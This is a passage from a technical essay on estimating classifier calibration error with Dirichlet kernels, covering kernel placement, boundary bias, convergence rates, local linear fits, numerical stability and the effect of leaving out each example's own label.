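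One repair is to reflect the spilled weight back inside. But Ouimet and Tolosana-Delgado (2020) point out in *Asymptotic properties of Dirichlet kernel density estimators* that many boundary corrections can produce negative densities. Negative weights would be a problem here too, because $\hat R$ could then leave the simplex.

Another approach is to move the data to a space without edges by taking the logarithm of each probability divided by the last one, and then use a Gaussian kernel. Aitchison and Lauder (1985), in *Kernel Density Estimation for Compositional Data*, compared this method with the Dirichlet kernel on data made up of proportions. According to Ouimet and Tolosana-Delgado, Aitchison and Lauder recommended the Dirichlet kernel when the data might be sparse. Log-ratios stretch distances near the corners. For two classes, 0.99 and 0.999 are as far apart as 0.50 and 0.91. A probability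 of exactly zero has no finite log-ratio.

### The kernel and its shape

A Dirichlet distribution has one positive parameter $\alpha_k$ for each class, and its density at a probability vector $z$ is

$$\frac{\Gamma(\alpha_1 + \dots + \alpha_K)}{\Gamma(\alpha_1)\cdots\Gamma(\alpha_K)}\;\prod_{k=1}^K z_k^{\alpha_k - 1} .$$

The fraction in front makes the density integrate to one. It uses the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers: $\Gamma(m+1) = m!$ for whole numbers $m$. To get a kernel with its peak at the vector $u$ and bandwidth $h$, set

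$$\alpha_k = \frac{u_k}{h} + 1 .$$

With two classes, the Dirichlet kernel is the Beta kernel, whose density at $z$ is proportional to $z^{u/h}(1-z)^{(1-u)/h}$, where $u$ and $z$ now stand for the probability of class 1.

The logarithm of the density is $\frac{1}{h}\sum_k u_k \log z_k$ plus a constant. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $\sum_k u_k\log(u_k/z_k)$ is never negative and is zero only when $z = u$, so $\sum_k u_k\log z_k$, and therefore the density, is largest at $z = u$.

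Adding 1 to each parameter keeps the kernel finite at the edges of the simplex. Without the 1, the exponent of $z_k$ would be $u_k/h - 1$, which is negative whenever $u_k < h$, and the kernel would be infinite where $z_k = 0$.

The price is that the mean no longer coincides with the peak. The mean of a Dirichlet distribution is each parameter divided by their sum. The parameters add up to $1/h + K$, so the mean is

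$$m_k = \frac{u_k/h + 1}{1/h + K} = \frac{u_k + h}{1 + Kh} ,$$

which lies slightly closer to the centre of the simplex than $u$ does. The variance of entry $k$ is

$$\frac{m_k(1-m_k)}{1/h + K + 1} \approx h\,u_k(1-u_k) .$$

$h$ behaves like a variance. The kernel's width is about $\sqrt{h\,u_k(1-u_k)}$, so halving it requires dividing $h$ by four. Ouimet and Tolosana-Delgado likewise find that $h$ corresponds to the square of an ordinary bandwidth. The squared width has the same form as the variance of a class frequency in $1/h$ random draws. With $h = 0.01$, the kernel's width is about the standard error of a frequency based on 100 draws.

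The width shrinks towards the edges. Here are the kernels for three classes and $h = 0.01$, where the parameters always add up to 103:

| Peak $u$ | Parameters | Mean | Standard deviation of each entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (34.3, 34.3, 34.3) | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | (0.046, 0.046, 0.046) |
| (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) | (91, 9, 3) | (0.883, 0.087, 0.029) | (0.031, 0.028, 0.016) |
| (0.99, 0.005, 0.005) | (100, 1.5, 1.5) | (0.971, 0.015, 0.015) | (0.016, 0.012, 0.012) |

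In the middle row, the kernel is almost twice as wide in the direction of the first class as in that of the third, whereas a Gaussian with one bandwidth has the same width in every direction.

The approximation for the width is good at the centre, where it gives 0.047. In the last row it gives 0.010, 0.007 and 0.007, which are much too small because $u_k$ is smaller than $h$ there. The kernel is also no longer bell-shaped there. *A multivariate normal approximation for the Dirichlet density and some applications* (Ouimet, 2021) bounds the difference between a Dirichlet distribution and the normal distribution with the same mean and covariances. The leading term of the bound grows with the square root of the ratio of the largest mean entry to the smallest, so it is about eight times as large for the last row as for the first.

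### Two places for the query point

A kernel weight involves two predictions: the query $u$, where we want to know $\hat R$, and a data point $z$, whose label we may use. The Dirichlet density isn't symmetric, so the weight depends on which of the two goes into the parameters.

In a query-centred kernel, the query determines the parameters of a Dirichlet density, which we evaluate at the data point. Ouimet and Tolosana-Delgado study this estimator and attribute it to Aitchison and Lauder. With two classes, it reduces to the Beta kernel that Song Xi Chen analysed in 1999. In a data-centred kernel, each data point determines the parameters, and we evaluate the density at the query. Popordanoska and colleagues use this version, with $\alpha_i = f(x_i)/h + 1$ for data point $i$, although the papers they cite for the kernels, by Chen and by Ouimet and Tolosana-Delgado, use the query-centred one.

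With query-centred weights, the gamma functions depend only on the query. They are the same for every data point and cancel in $\hat R$, which leaves

$$\prod_k z_k^{u_k/h} \;\propto\; \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{h}\sum_k u_k\log\frac{u_k}{z_k}\Big) = \exp\!\big(-\mathrm{KL}(u, z)/h\big).$$

The weight depends on the Kullback-Leibler divergence from query to data point and falls to 37% of its maximum when that divergence equals $h$.

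With data-centred weights, the gamma functions depend on the data point and stay. Stirling's approximation for the gamma function turns the weight into

$$\frac{\prod_k u_k^{z_k/h}}{\prod_k \Gamma(z_k/h + 1)} \;\approx\; \text{constant} \times \frac{\exp\!\big(-\mathrm{KL}(z, u)/h\big)}{\sqrt{z_1 z_2\cdots z_K}} .$$

The approximation holds when every $z_k$ is large compared with $h$. The divergence now takes its arguments in the opposite order, and the square root in the denominator gives extra weight to data points near the edges.

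When $1/h$ is a whole number, say 100, the data-centred weight is proportional to the probability that 100 draws from the query's distribution produce exactly the class shares in $z$. Likewise, the query-centred weight is proportional to the probability that 100 draws from the data point's distribution produce exactly the shares in $u$.

The table illustrates the size of the difference for two classes, $h = 0.01$ and a query at 0.90. It lists the weights of two neighbours as percentages of the weight of a data point at 0.90.

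| Neighbour's prediction | 0.85 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Query-centred weight | 34% | 13% |
| Data-centred weight | 25% | 26% |

The neighbour at 0.95 counts twice as much with data-centred weights. Query-centred weights favour the less confident neighbour here, which is consistent with the position of the kernel's mean.

The next table uses the earlier perfectly calibrated model, with evenly spread predictions and unlimited data. It compares the Gaussian kernel of width 0.05 with Beta kernels at $h = 0.01$, which have nearly the same width at 0.5. It shows the average density estimate as a fraction of the true density, and the value of $\hat R$. A perfect method would give a fraction of 1 and an $\hat R$ equal to the prediction.

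| Kernel | Density at 0.99 | $\hat R$ at 0.99 | Density at 0.999 | $\hat R$ at 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.58 | 0.956 | 0.51 | 0.960 |
| Beta, query-centred | 1.00 | 0.980 | 1.00 | 0.989 |
| Beta, data-centred | 0.84 | 0.988 | 0.42 | 0.996 |

Both Beta kernels give much better values of $\hat R$ than the Gaussian. The data-centred version gives the more accurate $\hat R$, but its density estimate is far too low at the edge. A data point at 0.95 contributes a kernel whose height falls to zero at 1, so if no prediction equals exactly 1, the estimated density there is zero.

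A data-centred density estimate is itself a density, because it averages densities. A query-centred estimate is far better near the edges but, as Ouimet and Tolosana-Delgado note, does not integrate to exactly one in a finite sample. This total does not affect $\hat R$, because constants cancel. The collapse would affect an estimator that weights the gaps by the estimated density, like the integral in *Mix-n-Match*.

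The ranking for $\hat R$ depends on predictions being evenly spread. When predictions cluster at the corners, confident neighbours are also more numerous, so giving them extra weight adds to an imbalance instead of offsetting one. I see no general reason to prefer either placement for networks.

### The consistency proof relies on the other placement

To prove that their estimator converges to the true calibration error, Popordanoska and colleagues (2022) cite a theorem of Ouimet and Tolosana-Delgado. That theorem is about query-centred kernels, but their estimator is data-centred, so the proof as written does not cover it.

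The theorem is false for data-centred kernels. According to the theorem, the largest error of the density estimate goes to zero over a region that excludes only a thin strip along the edges, which has width $h$ when there are two classes. But if the predictions are evenly spread, the average data-centred estimate at distance $h$ from the edge approaches 83% of the true density as $h$ shrinks, however much data there is.

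The conclusion about $\hat R$ probably still holds in the data-centred case, although a proof is missing. At any fixed prediction inside the simplex, both kernels approach the same narrow bell curve as $h$ goes to zero, so both density estimates converge under the usual conditions. Near an edge, the missing 17% affects the numerator and the denominator alike and cancels if $R$ is smooth.

Even for query-centred kernels, the theorem does not cover the bandwidth that minimises the average squared error, whatever the number of classes. Besides a Lipschitz density, it requires $h$ to shrink more slowly than $n^{-1/(2d+1)}$, where $d = K-1$ is the dimension of the simplex. For three classes this rate is $n^{-1/5}$, but the error-minimising bandwidth shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$. However, $\hat R$ requires convergence only at each separate prediction, which for query-centred kernels follows from the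 formulas for bias and variance.

### Bias, variance and the best possible rate

If the density $p$ of predictions has two continuous derivatives, Ouimet and Tolosana-Delgado show that the bias of the query-centred density estimate is of order $h$ everywhere, including at the edges. This is what the literature means by saying that Dirichlet kernels are free of boundary bias. For two classes, the bias is approximately

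$$h\Big[(1-2u)\,p'(u) + \tfrac12\,u(1-u)\,p''(u)\Big].$$

The first term comes from the gap between the kernel's mean and its peak, and the second from its width. At $u = 1$ the second term vanishes but the first does not, so the bias is $-h\,p'(1)$. The estimator is therefore good at the edge mainly if the density is flat there. Shunpu Zhang and Rohana Karunamuni criticised the Beta kernel for this. Ouimet and Tolosana-Delgado report that the pair found it no better than simple reflection for densities that level off at the ends, and worse than purpose-built boundary kernels for densities that do not. A confident network is the unfavourable case, because the density of its predictions rises steeply towards the corners.

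The variance of the density estimate is of order $1/(n h^{d/2})$ in the interior. The kernel covers a volume of roughly $h^{d/2}$, so roughly $n h^{d/2}$ examples contribute to the estimate. Near an edge the kernel is narrower, and the variance increases by a factor of order $h^{-1/2}$ for each entry of the query close to zero.

This increase does less harm to $\hat R$ than to the density estimate, because labels vary little where one class is nearly certain. Genest and Ouimet give the variance of a smoothed response, and for 0/1 labels from a calibrated two-class model it becomes

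$$\mathrm{Var}\,\hat R(u) \approx \frac{\sqrt{u(1-u)}}{n\,\sqrt{4\pi h}\;p(u)} .$$

With 10,000 evenly spread predictions and $h = 0.01$, the standard deviation of $\hat R$ is 0.012 at a prediction of 0.5 and 0.008 at 0.95. It is even smaller near the corners if most of the network's predictions lie there.

Adding the squared bias to the variance gives the mean squared error of the density estimate,

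$$\text{mean squared error} \approx C_1 h^2 + \frac{C_2}{n\,h^{d/2}} ,$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend on the density and the query. The sum is smallest when $h$ is proportional to $n^{-2/(d+4)}$, and the error is then of order $n^{-4/(d+4)}$. That is $n^{-4/5}$ for two classes and $n^{-2/3}$ for three, and the rate keeps getting slower as classes are added. Genest and Ouimet obtain the same rate for regression on the simplex, the problem that $\hat R$ solves.

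No method could improve on this rate for all densities with two derivatives. In *Minimax properties of Dirichlet kernel density estimators*, Bertin, Genest and colleagues (2021) work out exactly when Dirichlet kernels reach the minimax rate, which is the best possible worst-case rate. They measure the error by its average $p$-th power and the density's smoothness by a number $\beta$, where $\beta = 2$ corresponds roughly to two derivatives.

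- For $p$ below 3 and $\beta$ up to 2, the estimator reaches the minimax rate with a suitable bandwidth. This includes absolute and squared error.
- For $p$ of 4 or more, or $\beta$ above 2, it cannot.
- For $p$ from 3 up to 4, they prove that it reaches the rate in some cases, which depend on the dimension.

Both failures follow from the formulas above. The bias is of order $h$ however smooth the density is. With two classes, the standard deviation of the density estimate grows like $u^{-1/4}$ as $u$ approaches zero, so its fourth power grows like $1/u$, whose integral near zero is infinite.

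The suitable bandwidth depends on $\beta$, which nobody knows in practice. According to Ouimet and Tolosana-Delgado, Karine Bertin and Nicolas Klutchnikoff constructed a procedure for two classes that chooses the Beta kernel's bandwidth from the data and still reaches the minimax rate.

Researchers have since relaxed other assumptions. Daayeb, Khardani and Ouimet (2025), in *Dirichlet kernel density estimation for strongly mixing sequences on the simplex*, study observations that depend on each other over time, such as predictions for successive video frames. When some observations are missing, the estimator in *Dirichlet kernel density estimation on the simplex with missing data* (2026) still has bias of order $h$ and variance of the same order as with complete data.

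All these results are for query-centred kernels, and most require a bounded density, which the predictions of confident networks may not have. The synthetic predictions that Popordanoska and colleagues use to test their estimator violate this condition. They draw the predictions uniformly from the simplex and sharpen them by temperature scaling with a temperature of 0.6. With two classes, the resulting density is unbounded because it grows like $u^{-0.4}$ as the predicted probability $u$ approaches zero.

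Real predictions can be worse, because rounding puts many of them at exactly 0 or 1. Christian Gouriéroux and Alain Monfort showed that the Beta kernel estimate of a density is inconsistent when a positive share of the data sits at an endpoint. They studied losses on defaulted loans, where total loss and full recovery are both common.

### Fitting a plane instead of taking an average

The bias formula also applies to $\hat R$ when predictions are spread evenly, with $R$ in place of $p$. For a calibrated two-class model, $R(u) = u$, so the slope is 1, the curvature is zero and the bias is about $h(1-2u)$. For a calibrated three-class model with $h = 0.01$, the average of $\hat R$ at the prediction (0.99, 0.005, 0.005) is (0.971, 0.015, 0.015), so the model shows an $L_1$ gap of 0.038 there despite being calibrated.

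Local linear regression removes this error. The weighted average is the constant that best fits the nearby labels. A local linear fit chooses a vector $a$ and a matrix $B$ to minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^n k(u, f_i)\,\big\lVert y_i - a - B(f_i - u)\big\rVert_2^2$$

and takes $a$ as the estimate at $u$. If $R$ is a straight-line function of the prediction, the estimate is right on average at any bandwidth. Calibration is a case of this kind, because a calibrated model has $R(u) = u$ everywhere.

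Genest and Ouimet compared the two methods, both with query-centred Dirichlet kernels, on six smooth functions over the triangle, such as $s_1 s_2$ and $\sqrt{s_1}+\sqrt{s_2}$. They used between 28 and 210 points and repeated each setting 100 times. The local linear fit had the smaller average squared error in every setting:

| Test | Error of the weighted average divided by error of the local linear fit |
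|---|---|
| Points on a regular grid | 1.6 to 5.8 |
| The same, measured only near the edges | 2.2 to 7.3 |
| Points drawn at random, mostly near the centre | 3.8 to 60 |

These numbers overstate how well the local linear fit would work for calibration. Genest and Ouimet chose each bandwidth by comparing the estimates with the true function, which is impossible with real data, and they describe no noise in the responses. Without noise, the comparison measures almost entirely bias.

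*On the Dirichlet-kernel Gasser–Müller estimator and its competitors* (Daayeb, Genest and colleagues, 2025) reports a more realistic test, which added noise and chose the bandwidth by leave-one-out cross-validation, which uses only the data. The local linear fit again had the lowest mean error in all 18 settings, but its advantage shrank as the sample grew. The weighted average had 2.2 to 4.5 times as much error with 28 points and 1.3 to 1.5 times as much with 105.

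Class labels are far noisier than the responses in either study. A label that is 1 with probability 0.7 has a standard deviation of 0.46. The advantage could therefore be smaller on real classifiers, which neither study tested.

The local linear fit does better than the weighted average because the weighted average has a leading bias term that depends on the function's slope, and the local linear fit does not. Genest and Ouimet give a bias formula for the weighted average that contains only the function's curvature, so both methods appear to have the same leading bias. This formula must be incomplete, because it gives a leading bias of zero for the calibrated model above, where the leading bias is $h(1-2u)$. They conjecture that smaller terms cancel near the edges for the local linear fit, but the slope term explains the results without this conjecture.

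Daayeb and colleagues also tested a third method, the Gasser-Müller estimator, and advise against using it. It divides the simplex into one cell per data point and weights each response by the integral of the kernel over its cell. It was the least accurate of the three in every setting with 105 points, and computing the integrals is slow. It has been shown to converge at the usual rate only up to dimension three, which means at most four classes.

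The main drawback of a local linear fit for calibration is that its estimates can fall outside the simplex. Suppose three equally weighted neighbours have predictions of 0.90, 0.94 and 0.98 for class 1, and labels of 0, 1 and 1. The best line through them reaches 1.29 at a query of 0.99, so the estimate is (1.29, −0.29). The entries still sum to one, but they aren't probabilities, and the Kullback-Leibler error is undefined because it needs the logarithm of a negative number. The weighted average gives (0.67, 0.33). Clipping or projecting the local linear estimate would restore valid probabilities but bring back some bias near the corners, where the fit is most useful. The fit also needs enough neighbours in every direction to determine a slope, and the number required grows with the number of classes.

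### Exact zeros and logarithms

In exact arithmetic, a softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities, never outputs zero, but rounding on a computer can produce a zero. In single precision, the larger probability in a two-class model rounds to exactly 1 once the two scores differ by more than about 17, and a program that computes the other probability by subtraction then gets 0.

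With data-centred weights, a query of (1, 0) gives zero weight to every data point that is not also exactly (1, 0). If many points are, $\hat R$ is the average of their labels, which is reasonable. If none are, the formula becomes zero divided by zero. With query-centred weights, the weight at the query (1, 0) is $z_1^{1/h}$, so nearby data points still contribute. But a data point at (1, 0) gets no weight at any query whose second entry is positive, even if that entry is only 0.000001.

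Replacing zeros with a small floor avoids division by zero, but the choice of floor can affect the estimate. With data-centred weights and $h = 0.01$, a query entry of zero and a neighbour's corresponding entry of 0.001 contribute a factor of 0.25 to the neighbour's weight if the floor is $10^{-6}$, but 0.06 if it is $10^{-12}$. Computing the logarithms of the probabilities directly from the raw scores is better, because single precision can represent a logarithm of −120 but would round the probability itself to zero.

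The kernel is easy to compute from these logarithms. The logarithm of a query-centred weight is

$$\frac{1}{h}\sum_k u_k\log z_k ,$$

so a single matrix product of the predictions with their logarithms gives all $n^2$ values. For data-centred weights, one swaps $u$ and $z$ in this formula and subtracts $\sum_k\log\Gamma(z_k/h+1)$ for each data point. Programs should use a log-gamma function for this, because in double precision the gamma function overflows for arguments above about 171, which a confident prediction reaches once $h$ is below about 0.006. Before converting the logarithms back, one subtracts the largest value for each query. This multiplies all its weights by the same constant, which cancels in $\hat R$, and guarantees that at least one weight equals 1.

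## What leaving out an example's own label corrects

When one evaluates the kernel estimate at an observed prediction $f_j$, the example with the most similar prediction is example $j$ itself. If its label enters the average, the prediction is partly compared with its own outcome. Popordanoska and colleagues therefore leave that label out, and they list low bias among the advantages of their estimator. Leaving the label out prevents some serious mistakes, but it does not remove the main upward bias, and with two classes it can slightly increase that bias.

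### An example as its own neighbour

Let $w_j$ be the share of the total weight at $f_j$ that belongs to example $j$, and let $\hat R_{-j}$ be the weighted average of all the other labels. Then

$$\hat R(f_j) = w_j\,y_j + (1-w_j)\,\hat R_{-j}, \qquad w_j = \frac{k(f_j,f_j)}{\sum_{i=1}^n k(f_j,f_i)} .$$

As the bandwidth $h$ shrinks, example $j$'s share of the total weight, $w_j$, approaches 1 unless other examples have exactly the same prediction, for instance because of rounding. As $w_j$ approaches 1, the estimate approaches $y_j$, and the reported calibration error approaches the full average loss, which is the Brier score for squared error and the log loss for Kullback-Leibler error.

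A calibrated two-class model with predictions close to 0.7 would have a reported squared error of 0.42, although its true error is zero. The VGG16 network discussed earlier would have a reported squared error equal to its full Brier score of 0.116, which corresponds to an $L_2$ error of 0.34.

The number of classes strongly affects how small $h$ must be for this to happen. The table shows the share of the weight that belongs to an example at the centre of the simplex when the other examples have their average total weight. It assumes 10,000 predictions spread evenly over the simplex and a query-centred Dirichlet kernel with $h = 0.01$.

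| Classes | Example's own share of the weight |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.08% |
| 3 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 6% |
| 8 | 62% |
| 10 | 91% |

At this bandwidth, an example's own label hardly affects the estimate with two classes but makes up almost all of it with ten. Narrower kernels have the same effect with fewer classes. With five classes, reducing the bandwidth to $h = 0.001$ raises the label's share of the estimate from 6% to 86%. Real networks put most predictions near the corners of the probability simplex, where an example has many neighbours and its own label has a smaller share. The share is larger for the scattered predictions elsewhere.

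### The leave-one-out formula

The leave-one-out estimate is

$$\hat R_{-j} = \frac{\sum_{i\neq j} k(f_j, f_i)\,y_i}{\sum_{i\neq j} k(f_j, f_i)} .$$

A program computes the $n \times n$ matrix of kernel weights, sets its diagonal to zero and then proceeds as before. If it stores logarithms of the weights, it sets the diagonal to minus infinity instead. *Calibration Error Estimator* (Popordanoska, 2022), the official code for the 2022 paper, adds the most negative number that single precision can represent to each diagonal entry, which has the same effect.

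The program has to remove the diagonal entries before it subtracts the largest logarithm in each row. Otherwise, the largest logarithm is usually the example's own, and all the other weights may round to zero when the program converts them back from logarithms.

Leaving out an example's own label can cause a numerical problem when its prediction is isolated, because all the remaining weights can be tiny. For up to 60 classes, Popordanoska's code for the canonical error replaces any total weight below $10^{-10}$ with $10^{-10}$ to avoid dividing by zero. If the true total is far smaller than that, every entry of $\hat R_{-j}$ comes out close to zero, so $\hat R_{-j}$ is no longer a probability vector and the example contributes an $L_1$ gap of about 1 whatever the labels are. Working with logarithms throughout, as the code does for more than 60 classes, avoids this.

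Published formulas differ on whether an example's own label counts toward its estimate. The kernel estimator printed in *Optimizing Estimators of Squared Calibration Errors in Classification* (Gruber and Bach, 2024) includes it. Popordanoska, Gruber and colleagues include it in their general definition of $\hat R$ but omit it from their refinement estimator. Comparing results from different papers therefore requires checking the code.

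Leaving out an example's own label also works only if the other labels carry independent information. If a test set contains two copies of the same photograph, both receive the same prediction and the same label, so removing one copy's diagonal entry still leaves that label in its estimate through the other copy. The estimate for each copy would have to leave out the whole group of duplicates.

### How much bias omission removes

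Consider a two-class model and suppose that all neighbours of example $j$ have the same true frequency $R$ of class 1 as the example itself. Let $v_i$ be the neighbours' weights, rescaled to sum to one without example $j$, and let

$$S = \sum_{i\neq j} v_i^2 .$$

$S$ is $1/m$ for $m$ equally weighted neighbours and 1 if a single neighbour has all the weight. Each label has variance $R(1-R)$, and the variance of a weighted sum of independent labels is the sum of the squared weights times that variance. If the model is calibrated, the true squared error is zero, so everything the estimator reports on average is bias. Counting the gap for class 1 only, the bias is

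$$R(1-R)\,\big[w^2 + (1-w)^2 S\big]$$

with the own label and $R(1-R)\,S$ without it. If the model is miscalibrated, the same amounts are added to the true squared gap.

In the earlier example with four neighbours, the weights were 1, 4, 4 and 1, so $S = 0.01 + 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.34$. The table gives the factor that multiplies $R(1-R)$ for different weights of the example's own label.

| Own weight | Own share $w$ | Factor with own label | Factor without |
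|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.254 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.262 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.335 | 0.34 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 0.584 | 0.34 |
| 300 | 0.97 | 0.937 | 0.34 |

Omission makes the bias worse in the first three rows. The own label is as good an observation of $R$ as any other label, so including it means averaging five labels instead of four, which reduces the noise. It does harm only when it dominates the average. Comparing the two formulas shows that omission lowers the bias only when

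$$w > \frac{2S}{1+S},$$

which is 0.51 in this example. A bell-shaped kernel that gives neighbours weights of 4 and 1 at distances of 0.02 and 0.08 would give the example itself a weight of about 4.4. Leaving it out would then raise the factor from 0.257 to 0.34, or by about a third.

A general rule follows for bell-shaped kernels with many neighbours. Squaring a bell curve makes it narrower by a factor of $\sqrt2$ in every direction, so $S$ is about $w/2^{(K-1)/2}$. The condition $w > 2S$ then holds only for four or more classes. For the evenly spread predictions above, this gives:

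- With two classes, omission raises the bias, but by less than 0.1%.
- With three, the two versions are practically equal.
- With five, $w$ is 0.060 and $S$ is 0.017, and omission lowers the factor from 0.018 to 0.017.
- With ten, the own label alone contributes $0.91^2 = 0.83$ to the factor, and omission can remove most of the bias.

Leaving out an example's own label matters most for canonical calibration with many classes. For top-label and class-wise errors, which use a single probability, it makes little difference to the bias once an example has many neighbours.

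### Where the own label must be left out

Several other calculations go wrong if the own label stays in, even with two classes.

Leaving out an example's own label makes it possible to choose the bandwidth $h$ by checking how well $\hat R(f_j)$ predicts $y_j$. With the label included, the difference between the two is $(1-w)(\hat R_{-j} - y_j)$, where $w$ is the label's weight in the estimate and $\hat R_{-j}$ is the estimate without it. This difference shrinks to zero as $h$ does, so the smallest bandwidth would always look best. Choosing $h$ by the likelihood of the estimated density has the same problem, because the height of an example's own kernel grows without limit as $h$ shrinks, so that method uses the leave-one-out likelihood.

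The same problem affects any test of $\hat R$ as a recalibrated forecast. Under the assumptions above, the average squared difference between $y_j$ and the estimate is

$$R(1-R)\,(1-w)^2(1+S)$$

with the own label. Even a forecaster who knew $R$ would have an average of $R(1-R)$. With $S = 0.34$ and an own share of one third, the calculation gives 0.60 times that value, and with an own share of 0.75 it gives 0.08 times. The recalibrated forecast would appear to beat the best possible one. Without the own label the factor is 1.34, which correctly shows a forecast somewhat worse than $R$.

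During training, the optimiser tries to reduce a penalty computed from the estimate. Popordanoska and colleagues computed the estimate on batches of 64 or 128 examples, where an example's own label has a much larger share of the weight than in a test set of thousands. If that share is close to 1, a squared-error penalty is just the Brier score on the training labels. Reducing it would then train the network to fit those labels, and the penalty would no longer measure calibration separately.

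However, leaving out an example's own label causes a problem when a small batch has only one example of a class. No other example has that label, so the example's estimate for its class is zero. Popordanoska warns in the code that when training with the version for many classes, each class present must have at least two examples, because otherwise the gradient is undefined. In a batch of 128 examples drawn from 100 equally common classes, about 36 classes would have exactly one example.

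Finally, leaving out example $j$ simplifies proofs. $\hat R_{-j}$ then depends only on the other examples, so one can fix $f_j$ and treat the estimate there as an ordinary kernel estimate from an independent sample. Popordanoska and colleagues use this to prove that their estimator is consistent. The $n$ gaps in the average still depend on each other because they share labels. But each gap is bounded, so if a typical gap converges to its true value, the average does too.

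The estimator can be consistent even if it includes an example's own label. If the number of examples within a bandwidth grows with the sample size, $w$ goes to zero, and the estimates with and without that label converge to the same value.

### Copying the nearest neighbour's label

Leaving out an example's own label does not protect against a bandwidth that is too small. As $h$ shrinks, the largest remaining weight dominates the others, and $\hat R_{-j}$ becomes the label of the nearest neighbour. Zhou, Popordanoska and Blaschko (2026), in *Bandwidth Selection in Kernel Density Estimation for Model Calibration*, call the result a "nearest-neighbor label sampler".

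For the calibrated model with predictions near 0.7, the neighbour's label is 1 with probability about 0.7, just like the example's own label, so the average squared distance between the label and the prediction is again 0.42. In general, if neighbours have nearly the same predictions and the same $R$, the leave-one-out estimate at a tiny bandwidth is about the Brier score, whether or not the model is miscalibrated. This is the case $S = 1$ in the bias formulas, and the corresponding case when the own label is included is $w = 1$.

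Both versions are therefore close to the Brier score at small bandwidths and fall as the bandwidth grows and more labels enter the average. If a leave-one-out estimate is close to the model's Brier score, the bandwidth may be too small.

### The variance that remains

The general formula for the squared error at one prediction separates the two ways in which $\hat R$ can be wrong. Let $b$ be the smoothing bias, the difference between the average value of $\hat R$ and $R$. Then, for one class,

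$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat R - f)^2\big] = (R-f)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat R) + 2(R-f)\,b + b^2 .$$

The variance term is always positive. The term with $2(R-f)\,b$ can have either sign, so smoothing can lower the estimate of miscalibration as well as raise it. If the model is calibrated, that term is zero, and both remaining errors raise the estimate.

Zhou and colleagues derive this formula and the matching one for refinement. The refinement at one prediction is $R(1-R)$, and replacing $R$ with $\hat R$ lowers it on average by $\mathrm{Var}(\hat R)$. Noise in $\hat R$ therefore shifts part of the average loss from refinement to calibration error, which makes the model look better at separating the classes and worse calibrated than it is.

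In the four-neighbour case, suppose the model is calibrated and $R = 0.8$ for the example and all its neighbours. The true calibration error is 0 and the refinement is 0.16. When the example's own label is left out, the variance of $\hat R$ is $0.34 \times 0.16 = 0.054$. This shifts the average estimates by 0.054, to 0.054 for the calibration error and 0.106 for the refinement. They still add up to 0.16, the correct average loss.

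The indirect estimate is also too high, because a refinement that is too low by 0.054 makes the calibration error too high by 0.054. When the smoothing bias is small, the direct and indirect estimates therefore agree on average, even though both are too high.

For several classes, adding the variances of all the entries gives

$$S\,\big(1 - \lVert R\rVert_2^2\big),$$

which is $S$ times the Brier refinement at that prediction. A confident prediction that is usually right thus adds little to the bias even if it has few neighbours. The bias comes mainly from uncertain predictions, and these are often the ones with few neighbours.

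Popordanoska, Gruber and colleagues use a Taylor expansion to show that any Bregman divergence has a similar bias, because the function $F$ that defines it is curved. For Kullback-Leibler error with two classes, Zhou and colleagues obtain

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat R)}{2R(1-R)} .$$

The factor $1/\big(R(1-R)\big)$ grows without bound as $R$ approaches 0 or 1. But if the neighbours share the same $R$, the variance is $R(1-R)\,S$, so this factor cancels and the bias is about $S/2$ at every prediction. With $K$ classes it is about $(K-1)S/2$. Confident predictions therefore contribute as much to this bias as uncertain ones, unlike with squared error. The approximation requires several expected labels of each class among the neighbours, and there are often fewer near a corner of the probability simplex.

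In experiments by Zhou and colleagues where the true calibration error was known, leave-one-out estimates were still far from it when the bandwidth was too small. With four classes, 20,000 synthetic examples and a bandwidth chosen by leave-one-out likelihood, the estimate of the canonical squared error was off by 0.017 on average. It was off by 0.0005 when they used their own method, which tends to choose a wider bandwidth. Both estimates left out each example's own label, so the difference comes from the bandwidth alone.

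Econometricians make the same distinction between sources of error. *Bias Correction and Robust Inference in Semiparametric Models* (2019) identifies a bias in some kernel-based estimators that can be avoided by leaving each observation out of its own estimate. Doing so does not remove the separate biases associated with small and large bandwidths.

### Products of two different labels

In some simpler problems, leaving each observation out of its own estimate does remove a definite upward bias. *Alternative Asymptotics and the Partially Linear Model with Many Regressors* (2015) gives the example of estimating the integral of a squared density $p^2$, which is also the average value of $p$ over the data. The estimator averages the kernel $\mathcal K_h(x_i - x_j)$ over all pairs with $i \neq j$. Including the pairs with $i=j$ would add roughly $\mathcal K_h(0)/n$, which is always positive.

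The squared calibration error contains the square of $\hat R$, and squaring this average multiplies each remaining label by itself even after example $j$ is removed. For 0/1 labels, $y_i^2 = y_i$, which averages to $R$, whereas the product of two different labels averages to $R^2$. Since $R$ is larger than $R^2$ unless $R$ is 0 or 1, these squared labels bias the estimate upward.

The 2022 correction removes these squares. Write $k_i$ for the weight of example $i$ at the prediction $f_j$, and let all sums leave out example $j$. If the neighbours share the same $R$, then

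$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_i k_i y_i\Big)^2 - \sum_i k_i^2 y_i^2\Big] = \sum_{i\neq m} k_i k_m\,\mathbb{E}[y_i]\,\mathbb{E}[y_m] = R^2\Big[\Big(\sum_i k_i\Big)^2 - \sum_i k_i^2\Big] .$$

Dividing by the last bracket gives an estimate of $R^2$ that is right on average:

$$\widehat{R^2} = \frac{\big(\sum_i k_i y_i\big)^2 - \sum_i k_i^2 y_i^2}{\big(\sum_i k_i\big)^2 - \sum_i k_i^2} .$$

The preprint by Popordanoska and colleagues gives this formula with $y_i$ in the last sum of the denominator too. That must be a misprint, because the denominator in the preprint's appendix contains only kernel weights, and the version published at NeurIPS has no label there.

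The four neighbours have labels 1, 0, 1 and 1. The weighted sum of labels is 6, and the squares of its terms sum to $1 + 16 + 1 = 18$. The numerator is $36 - 18 = 18$ and the denominator is $100 - 34 = 66$, so $\widehat{R^2}$ is 0.273. The plug-in value is $0.6^2 = 0.36$. The misprinted denominator would be $100 - 18 = 82$, giving 0.220, which is too low.

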